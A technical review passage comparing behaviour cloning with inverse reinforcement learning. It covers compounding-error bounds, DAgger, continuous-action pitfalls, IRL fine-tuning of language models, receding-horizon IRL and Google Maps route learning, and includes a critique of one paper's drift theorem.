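These results seem to conflict with those of MacGlashan and Littman, whose learner with $h = 0$ failed all three navigation tests while longer horizons did better. Part of the explanation is that a discount factor near zero acts like $h = 1$ rather than $h = 0$. In LP-IRL the reward depends only on the state, so all actions in a state have the same immediate reward and differ only in the states they lead to. As $\hat\gamma$ approaches zero, the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward in the next state, as MacGlashan and Littman's planner does with $h = 1$. The LP-IRL experiments therefore compare short and long lookahead, and do not include pure copying.

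The reward class explains the rest. If the reward can be any function of state and action, the log-policy reward is available at every horizon, so the horizon doesn't restrict the learner.

A free reward for each state, as in LP-IRL, is more restrictive, but shortening the horizon doesn't restrict it further. Pick any value $V(s)$ for each state, and set

$$R(s) = V(s) - \hat\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s').$$

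This reward produces those values at $\hat\gamma$, and the best action in each state is the one that leads to the highest expected value. The same policies are therefore available at every $\hat\gamma$ above zero, subject to LP-IRL's limits on the size of rewards and the margin between actions. A smaller set of policies is unlikely to explain why LP-IRL did better with a smaller discount factor. The discount factor more likely affected which of the many suitable rewards the algorithm selected, and so what it did in states it hadn't seen.

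When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the horizon does limit which behaviours the learner can produce. On the ring, suppose the only feature is whether the agent has just entered the goal. With one step of lookahead, a learner next to the goal can prefer or avoid it, but a learner in any other cell is indifferent between moves. With three steps, the same single weight can produce the shortest route from every cell. The shorter horizon allows fewer distinct behaviours, and the expert's is not among them, so more demonstrations would not help. In the navigation task, the distance features provided the missing information at $h = 1$ but not at $h = 0$, where the learner could not tell which move would bring it closer to the goal.

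## When does plain copying do as well as inferring a goal?

Lookahead can protect a learner from drift and from changes in the goal or dynamics. Drift happens in an unchanged environment, when small mistakes take the learner to states the demonstrator never visited. When the goal or dynamics change, even a perfect copy of the demonstrator's actions can be wrong. Copying can overcome drift with better data or a better loss function, but a learner needs a reward or some further assumption to cope with change.

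### How mistakes add up

The standard argument against copying is the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound that Bagnell describes, and it concerns drift. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and that a copying policy picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon_t$ in the states the expert reaches at step $t$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over a task of $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the copier visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on it may pay the full cost on each of the $T-t+1$ remaining steps. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most

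$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

If a model that copies a commuter has a 1% chance of error at each of 12 junctions, the sum on the left is 0.78. If a mistake at one junction didn't affect the others, the expected loss would be 0.12.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite a case of this quadratic growth in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, so in effect one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps instead of one.

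### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states the learner itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

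After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

For the guarantee, let $\varepsilon$ now be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that hands control to the expert after $t$ steps differs in only one decision from a policy that hands over a step earlier, so its expected cost is higher by at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up these differences over the whole task gives an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$.

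For the commuter, $u$ might be the few minutes lost by one wrong turn followed by perfect driving. If the wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and its policy class must contain a policy that does well on all the states DAgger has collected.

In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer from small images, with a person as the expert. Ordinary copying did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the controller trained by ordinary copying often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The DAgger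 controller learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units of distance in each stage.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner read words one letter at a time. Using the previous letter as a feature raised accuracy from 82% to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. In this task, earlier mistakes affect only one part of the input, so there is less drift to correct.

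DAgger never infers a reward, so these results show that copying can recover from drift without one. But the expert must keep answering questions, which can be hard for a person who has to say how to steer while the learner is driving.

### When the original demonstrations are enough

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ask when a learner can do without this extra help. They assume unlimited demonstrations to isolate the effect of drift. The answer then depends on whether the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. They measure the second condition by a number $C$, where the learner reaches no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does.

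| Regime | Class contains the expert's policy | $C$ is finite | Extra cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | none |
| Goldilocks | no | yes | at most $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon)$ |
| Hard | no | no | up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is again the error rate in the expert's states. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$, the Goldilocks bound is 5 instead of 100. $C$ is large when the expert is very consistent, because such an expert rarely shows what to do after a mistake.

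In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace the expert's further advice. Spencer and colleagues run the learner in simulation, estimate how much more often than the expert it reaches each demonstrated state, and give that state more weight in training. This removes $C$ from the bound, which becomes $uT(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated weights. (Sampling-based RHIRL, which also uses a simulator, has an error bound that is linear in $T$ too.)

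Features that record past actions make drift worse. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a copier can predict recorded braking almost perfectly from the previous action. When the copier drives, the previous action is its own, so one unnecessary touch of the brake leads to another. In 2009, Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues combined a classifier with path costs, and features of taxi drivers' past decisions improved the model's predictions of withheld turns. But those tests supplied the driver's real history at each turn, so they could not reveal this problem.

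Spencer and colleagues found that copying nearly always came within the expert's margin of error on seven common simulated control tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. It scored 5,349 on a walking task where the expert scored 5,496, and 4,605 on Half-Cheetah, where the expert scored 4,487. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot task, where copying scored 3,353 and the expert scored 4,186, but scores on that task varied widely. The experts were trained agents whose policies a neural network could represent, which puts these tasks in the Easy regime. The results therefore give more reason to doubt these benchmarks as tests of drift than to trust copying with human demonstrators.

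### Removing the square

Real learners have limited data, and for them the choice of loss function matters. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study copying with the log loss, which trains a policy to give the demonstrated actions as high a probability as possible. Their main guarantee has three conditions:

- The policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy.
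- The expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.
- The total reward in an episode is between 0 and $R$.

With $n$ demonstrated trajectories and a finite class of policies, the copier's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This bound depends on task length $T$ only through $R$ and $\ln|\Pi|$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the policy also has a separate rule for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, and the bound is quadratic again. Linear growth therefore requires a policy that shares parameters across steps, as most neural-network policies do.

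The proof considers whole trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the copier disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The copier can lose at most $R$ in such an episode and nothing in any other, so its expected loss is at most $R\rho$. The value of $\rho$ is the same whether it is measured on the expert's trajectories or the copier's, because they are identical up to the first disagreement. Training with the log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trajectories. Standard results for that method show that $\rho$ is below a multiple of $\ln|\Pi|/n$, however long the trajectories are.

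The older bound is still correct, but it holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as $T$ grows. If the copier's mistakes are spread thinly over many episodes, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as $T$ grows because $\rho$ does not. If the mistakes cluster in a few episodes, the older bound counts all of them, although only the first in each episode can start the damage.

The guarantee is weaker for experts whose choices vary in the same situation, as people's usually do. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed level can grow with $T^2$, even if the policy shares its parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, even for methods that query the expert. The number grows only linearly if no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount. A commuter who picks at random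 between two equally good streets meets this condition, but one who sometimes gets on the wrong motorway may not.

The guarantee also weakens when no policy in the class matches the expert. If the best policy in the class errs at a rate $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, the standard bound for a copier that minimises its number of mistakes includes a term $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which is quadratic in $T$ when $R = T$. More data can't reduce this term. This happens in Spencer and colleagues' Hard regime.

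Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game. They gave the copier the same network architecture as the expert and scaled the rewards so that $R$ stayed constant. The copier's loss did not grow with task length in these tests, but it did in a task that required closing a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer.

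### Continuous actions

A copier can choose exactly the same turn as the driver at a junction, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the argument about whole trajectories fails for this reason. A learner may predict every angle to within a tiny error and still disagree with the expert at every step, so $\rho = 1$.

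The small errors can then grow exponentially. Suppose a deviation $x_t$ from the expert's path follows either $x_{t+1} = 1.05x_t + u_t$ or $x_{t+1} = -1.05x_t + u_t$, and the learner doesn't know which. If the learner steers by the rule $u_t = kx_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.05 + k$ in the first case or $-1.05 + k$ in the second. These two factors are 2.1 apart, so at least one has an absolute value of at least 1.05, whatever $k$ is.

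That example is unstable, since a deviation grows if the learner does nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem covers systems in which deviations die out exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. They construct two such systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Any smooth rule that copies the expert's responses in the demonstrated direction must amplify deviations in another direction in at least one of them. The learner's error in use can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor proportional to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. At $T = 100$, $1.05^T$ is about 131.

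The theorem applies to a learner that doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise in the environment. The learner's policy must depend only on the current state, its average action must vary smoothly with the state, and any random noise must be the same in every state. Under these conditions the training method makes no difference, so IRL without further access to the environment fails in the same way as copying.

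Copying can avoid exponential growth in deviations if the conditions are relaxed. A policy can carry out a short sequence of actions without checking the state in between, so that the system's own stability damps the deviations. In the researchers' simulation, policies that did this avoided exponential growth, while ordinary copying did worse than steering at random. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent exponential growth, if the policies are smooth and the expert's control is stable. A learner that knows the dynamics can reject any policy that amplifies deviations. Tree-search RHIRL assumes the learner knows the dynamics, but a deviation that grows by 5% a step may barely affect the reward within a short lookahead.

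If deviations can grow when the learner does nothing, a further theorem shows that the error of any method that learns from demonstrations alone, whatever its policy class, can double with each step until it reaches a fixed limit. These results describe worst cases, so they do not conflict with Foster and colleagues' results on the walker, which also has continuous actions. But they show that good results on one such task do not guarantee good results on others.

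### Is a reward worth estimating?

All these guarantees compare the learner with the expert in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared copying with IRL in that environment and after its dynamics changed.

Their theory favours copying. With discounting, they bound the loss of a classifier that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ by a multiple of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$. The bound for SCIRL, an IRL method, has the same kind of term plus an error from estimating how often the expert will encounter each feature. However, the comparison is uneven because the classifier's bound holds for any reward, including the true one, whereas SCIRL's bound is on the loss under the reward it has learned.

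For the experiments, the researchers generated 100 random problems with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Each learner saw one expert trajectory of between 50 and 500 steps, and the researchers repeated this 100 times per problem. They compared a classifier with SCIRL and a second method, Relative Entropy IRL, and measured the share of the expert's value that each learner lost. The result depended on the true reward:

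| True reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Random value for every state and action | classifier best as data increased | classifier best |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | IRL improved, classifier slightly worse | IRL beat a perfect copy, given enough data |
| Random value for every state | IRL better | IRL beat a perfect copy, with less data |

When every action has its own reward, planning adds little because the immediate reward largely determines the best choice. The learner also has many separate rewards to learn. Planning helps more when rewards are rare or depend only on the state, because an action then matters mainly for the states it leads to.

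Piot and colleagues changed the dynamics 50 times for each problem by altering the transition probabilities, without changing which next states each action could lead to. The "perfect copy" in the table is the expert's original policy, so imitating the expert more closely can't improve on it. The IRL methods beat it, which is direct evidence that more data or a better loss can't replace a reward after such a change. However, the IRL learners planned with exact knowledge of the dynamics, which a learner in a new environment would often lack.

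The study did not test changed goals. MacGlashan and Littman's learners with lookahead reached a moved goal, but only because their rewards depended on the goal's colour. If they had learned a separate reward value for each location, they would have gone back to the old one.

A copying policy that takes the destination as an input, and is trained on trips to many destinations, may generalise to a new one. If a road closes, an expert can supply the missing data by labelling the states the policy reaches with the right actions, as in DAgger. Both approaches need more varied demonstrations, but neither assumes that a learned reward will transfer.

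### A single coefficient in language models

Piot and colleagues later worked on combining the two approaches in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* and *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) extends this line of work to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. These dynamics never change, so IRL can help with drift here but has no new dynamics to adapt to.

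Fine-tuning on example texts normally means copying with the log loss. Wulfmeier and colleagues add one term and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\lambda\big(\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log\pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $v$ is a value function that the model computes from its own scores for the possible tokens. At $\lambda = 0$ only the log loss remains, which is next-token copying. The expression inside the square is the reward that corresponds to the policy $\pi$ and the values $v$, in the same form as the family of rewards that includes the copying reward. Raising $\lambda$ penalises large rewards of this kind, and so ties each token's probability to the change in value that the token brings.

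This range differs from the one in tree-search RHIRL because the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly the values influence training, not how many steps ahead they reach. Any $\lambda$ above zero links each token to the value of the text that follows. The fine-tuned model also generates text directly from its policy, without planning again from the learned reward.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation, mathematics and translation, using T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. IRL improved task performance slightly and the variety of answers more. The performance gains were larger with little training data and with longer target texts, as one would expect if IRL reduces drift. On the smallest summarisation datasets, copying got worse as training went on, while IRL did not.

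The added term slows training slightly for a small model and more for a large one. An update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest T5, and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest. These versions learn only from the example texts. Another version also trains on text the model has generated, which takes a further 1,823 milliseconds per update for the largest model. In a test on the smallest T5, training on generated text improved variety but barely affected accuracy. The researchers point out that a language model can't take back a token once it has written it, which limits what it can learn about recovering from mistakes.

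They also correlated the total reward of generated texts with each task's standard scores to check whether the learned rewards reflect quality.

| Task | Score | IRL reward | Copying reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The IRL rewards clearly carry information about quality that the copying rewards lack. But they come from the version of IRL that also trained on generated text, so it saw weaker answers to compare with the examples, while the copier did not. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this extra data important for consistent correlations across the tasks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the IRL term and how much from the added data.

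## What does a limited horizon buy in large problems?

Learning a reward takes more computation than copying because the learner has to plan again each time it changes the reward. On a grid of 900 cells this takes seconds, even with a long lookahead. On a map with 200 million road segments, or for a simulated robot with eight continuous controls, planning the whole task can require too much computation to do even once, let alone after every update.

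### Sampling plans instead of searching a tree

Tree-search RHIRL tries every action at every step, which is impossible when an action is a steering angle or a motor torque. The sampling-based method in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu) draws random sequences of controls instead. It works with costs, which are negative rewards, and needs a simulator that it can reset to any state it reaches. The demonstrations contain states but no actions.

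The lookahead is $K$ steps. A plan has intended controls $u_0,\dots,u_{K-1}$, and noise with covariance $\Sigma$ turns these into the executed controls $V = (v_0,\dots,v_{K-1})$. The learner assumes that the expert minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} g(x_k;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} u_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} u_k.$$

The first sum, written $S(V)$, is the cost of the states $x_k$ that the plan passes through. A small neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes $g$, and this is the only part the learner has to find. The second sum penalises large controls, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

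1. From the current state, sample $M$ control sequences around the current plan $U$, which starts as all zeros.
2. Run each sequence $V_j$ in the simulator and add up its state cost $S(V_j)$.
3. Give each sequence a weight $w_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}S(V_j) - \sum_k u_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_k\right)$, scaled so that the weights sum to one.
4. Take the pieces of demonstration that begin at the same time step and last at most $K$ steps. Change $\theta$ so that these pieces become cheaper compared with the sampled plans.
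5. Replace $U$ with the weighted average of the samples, execute its first control, move the plan forward one step and return to step 1. When the task ends, start a new episode.

Apart from step 4, this is an existing control method called model-predictive path integral control (MPPI). In theory, the best distribution of control sequences under MPPI is $p_Q(V) \propto p_B(V)\,e^{-S(V)/\lambda}$, where $p_B$ is a normal distribution centred on zero control. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E \,\|\, p_Q)$, which measures how badly $p_Q$ predicts sequences drawn from the expert's distribution $p_E$. It is zero only if the two are the same. Its gradient is

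$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p_Q}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}\right]\right) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S(V_i)}{\partial\theta} - \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\frac{\partial S(V_j)}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

where the first sum runs over $N$ pieces of demonstration. (The paper prints an extra factor of $1/M$ before the second sum, which doesn't fit weights that sum to one.)

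Suppose the state cost is $\theta$ times a car's distance from the centre of its lane, with $\theta = \lambda = 1$ and a current plan of zero control. Three sampled plans have total distances of 2, 3 and 5, so their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and their weighted average distance is 2.36. The expert's piece has a total distance of 1. The gradient is $1 - 2.36 = -1.36$, so the learner raises $\theta$, which increases the penalty for leaving the centre.

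Separating state cost from control cost lets the learner work without the expert's actions. The control cost has no parameters to learn, so only $S$ appears in the gradient, and the recorded states are enough to compute it. But the separation also rules out some plausible preferences. For example, a sharp turn of the wheel must have the same control cost on ice as on a dry road, so any difference in total cost has to come from the states it leads to. The control cost also depends on the noise, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ lowers the cost of large controls where the noise is large. In their experiments, Xu, Gao and Hsu treated $\Sigma$ as unknown and replaced it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which they chose by trial for each task.

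Like the 2015 method, this one ignores everything beyond its lookahead, so the learned cost may have to compensate for that. Xu, Gao and Hsu acknowledge that local planning may tie the learned cost to the optimiser used in training, and they leave open whether the cost would work with a different optimiser.

### Six control tasks

Xu, Gao and Hsu compared their method with three others on six simulated tasks. AIRL and GAIL both train a policy against a classifier, but GAIL doesn't recover a cost for later use. The third method, f-IRL, searches for a reward that makes the learner visit the same states as the expert. The tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum with one control to driving a racing car from 96 × 96 pixel images. The table gives each learner's average return as a fraction of the expert's, with no, mild and high noise in the controls.

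| Task | Sampling-based RHIRL | f-IRL | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.06 / 1.07 / 1.08 | 1.07 / 1.06 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.80 |
| LunarLander | 1.05 / 1.04 / 1.20 | 0.76 / 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Hopper | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.82 / 0.43 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.50 / 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.64 / 0.51 |
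| Ant | 0.86 / 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.00 |
| CarRacing | 0.40 / 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

Without noise, RHIRL and f-IRL were about equal on four tasks, and RHIRL was clearly better at LunarLander and CarRacing. In CarRacing, RHIRL learned to stay in its lane and take sharp turns, but it drove too slowly and reached only 40% of the expert's return. After 30 million steps, f-IRL could follow a straight lane but still failed at sharp turns.

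High noise cut the expert's return in Ant from 5,759 to 253, so RHIRL's ratio of 0.91 there means a return of only about 230. In Pendulum the expert's return is negative, so a ratio above 1, taken literally, would mean a worse result than the expert's, although the paper treats higher ratios as better on every task. The main text reports ten runs per experiment, while the appendix bases its averages on three.

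The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a short horizon either. RHIRL models noise in the controls, and its planner can reset the simulator to any state along the way. The other methods trained a policy network with a standard algorithm and didn't model the noise. The comparison also left out plain copying, which would have needed the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues found that copying nearly matched the expert on similar simulated tasks when it had those actions.

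A second test is more informative about generalization. The learners inferred a cost from noise-free demonstrations, then optimized a new policy for that cost with noise in the controls. Noise makes a task harder for any agent, so the expert's return under the same noise is a useful comparison. The table shows results at the highest noise level, as fractions of the expert's return without noise.

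| Task | Expert | Sampling-based RHIRL | f-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Hopper | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Ant | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| CarRacing | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

In LunarLander and Ant, RHIRL did better than the expert under noise. Its learned cost function was therefore useful for more than reproducing the demonstrations, at least under this one kind of change.

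### How far ahead to sample

Xu, Gao and Hsu varied the lookahead only in Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward for 1,000 steps.

| Lookahead $K$ | Final return | Simulator steps to settle above 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,100 | never |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

Planning 2% of the task ahead was therefore nearly as good as planning 10% ahead, and needed less than a tenth of the simulation. The difference in speed is probably because good plans are harder to find by random sampling when the horizon is longer. Hopper has three controls, so a plan has 60 numbers at $K = 20$ and 300 at $K = 100$. Each sample also takes five times as long to simulate at $K = 100$.

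The learner with $K = 5$ improved fastest at first but stopped improving at about a third of the expert's return. A cost that behaves like a value function could in principle make up for some of the missing lookahead. A neural network can represent many such functions, but the learner evidently didn't learn one that worked well.

For the other tasks, the researchers picked lookaheads between 15 and 40 steps by trial and error. The two tasks with the largest state spaces, Ant and CarRacing, had the shortest lookahead, at 15 steps.

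### What the error bound measures

Xu, Gao and Hsu also prove a bound on how far the learner drifts from the expert. Suppose that at every step the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions of $K$-step control sequences is below $\varepsilon$. By their Theorem 3.1,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_E,\,p_{\mathrm{RHC}}) < T\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

Here $p_E$ and $p_{\mathrm{RHC}}$ are the distributions of states that the expert and the learner visit, averaged over the $T$ steps of the task. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event, so it can't exceed 1. The paper contrasts this linear growth in $T$ with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for copying and presents the slower growth as a theoretical advantage of IRL.

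$T^2\varepsilon$ bounds a total cost and $T\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ bounds a distance between distributions, so the comparison doesn't work. For copying, the distance is also at most linear in $T$. If a copier errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in the expert's states, the chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, and until then it follows the expert's path. For the commuter's 12 junctions and a 1% error rate, the average distance is at most 0.065. Multiplying by 12 steps that each cost up to 1 gives the earlier bound of 0.78 on the copier's total cost, and this multiplication adds the second factor of $T$.

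The same multiplication applies to RHIRL, because a distribution averaged over time gives only the average cost per step, and the total is $T$ times larger. Xu, Gao and Hsu's theorem therefore bounds the excess total cost by a multiple of $T^2\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, although they state that this cost, too, grows linearly with $T$.

A fairer comparison assumes the same kind of accuracy for the copier. Suppose the KL divergence between the expert's and the copier's action distributions is below $\varepsilon$ in each state the expert visits. These divergences add up to at most $T\varepsilon$ over a trajectory. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, then limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the copier's bound is 0.07, while the bound in Theorem 3.1 is 0.71.

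The proof in the appendix also assumes "one-step recoverability", a condition missing from the theorem's statement. It requires that, whatever states the learner has reached, some policy can bring it back close to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. Xu, Gao and Hsu consider this natural because replanning keeps the learner near the expert, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. The condition fails for a hopping robot that has fallen over, since it can't return to mid-stride in one step. The proof then treats the recovery as exact and drops the remaining error at every step.

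The proof also uses an inequality that is false in general, namely that replacing one of the expert's next $K$ states with the learner's changes the time-averaged distribution no more than replacing all of them. Changes at different steps can cancel out. If the expert visits A and then B while the learner visits B and then A, replacing both states leaves the average unchanged, but replacing only the first puts both visits in B. Bounding the change at each step separately fixes this error, and the final result becomes $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$, the same as for the copier.

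The theorem is therefore not evidence that RHIRL drifts less than copying does. A better reason to expect less drift is that RHIRL, like DAgger, trains in states it has reached itself, though it uses the simulator instead of querying an expert.

### Routes for Google Maps

RHIP, the method that Barnes and colleagues describe in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, addresses a different bottleneck. Standard methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find the single best route through a very large road network quickly. But real drivers often take another route, and a model that predicts only the best one copes badly with this. Maximum-entropy IRL gives every possible route some probability, which takes much longer to compute because values have to spread through the network one road segment at a time. RHIP uses the expensive model near the traveller and the cheap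 one further away:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find $v^{(0)}(s)$, the highest total reward for getting from each road segment $s$ to the destination.
2. Repeat $H$ times: compute $Q^{(h)}(s,a) = r(s,a) + v^{(h-1)}(s')$ for each turn $a$ onto a segment $s'$, then $v^{(h)}(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q^{(h)}(s,a)}$.
3. Model a traveller who picks turns with probability proportional to $e^{Q^{(H)}(s,a)}$ for $H$ steps and then follows the best route to the destination.
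4. At each point on a recorded trip, predict the rest of the route twice, once with the model choosing the next turn and once with the turn the traveller took. Raise the reward of segments that are more common in the second prediction, and lower it for those more common in the first.

Suppose a left turn leads to one route worth $-10$, and a right turn leads to a junction with two routes worth $-10.5$ each. The table shows how the predicted chance of a left turn depends on $H$ and which older method RHIP becomes at each setting.

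| $H$ | Equivalent method | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum-margin planning | 100% |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 62% |
| 2 | none | 45% |
| ∞ | Maximum-entropy IRL | 45% |

At $H = 0$ the model uses only the best route. (Maximum-margin planning also requires the recorded route to beat the others by a set margin.) At $H = 1$ it compares the best route after each turn. From $H = 2$ it also counts the second route on the right, which makes turning right more likely.

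These models all plan to the destination, so RHIP infers a goal at both ends of its range. Lowering $H$ only changes how many alternative routes the model considers. It never turns RHIP into a copying method, whereas setting $h = 0$ does this to tree-search RHIRL.

The study is unusually large for IRL. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. The models have about 360 million parameters in total, most of them adjustments for single road segments. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years. They also simplified the road network by merging segments that had only one way out and splitting the busiest junctions, which made training 2.7 times as fast.

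The final driving model reproduced 49.6% of validation routes exactly, against 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. This is a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers the improvement was 24.1%, but this figure comes from only nine metropolitan areas because the researchers had no worldwide data for these vehicles. The table shows the percentage of routes reproduced exactly in those areas.

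| Model | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| RHIP, linear reward | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Maximum-margin planning ($H = 0$), largest reward | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Bayesian IRL ($H = 1$), largest reward | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL ($H = \infty$), largest reward | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP, largest reward | 50.3 | 55.6 |

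The larger reward model accounts for more of the improvement than the choice of $H$. For driving, the larger model improved RHIP by 4.8 percentage points, while going from $H = 0$ to $H = 1$, which allows for any randomness in the traveller's choices, added 3.1 points. RHIP beat the best competing IRL method by only about 0.2 points in each column, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122, and it had the advantage of choosing among three horizons.

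A moderate $H$ makes training faster. In a separate comparison, $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL, but accuracy ranged only from about 45.2% to 45.4% across horizons. Barnes and colleagues suggest that $H = 10$ may have been the most accurate because people consider many routes nearby and simplify further away, but such a small difference is weak evidence for this.

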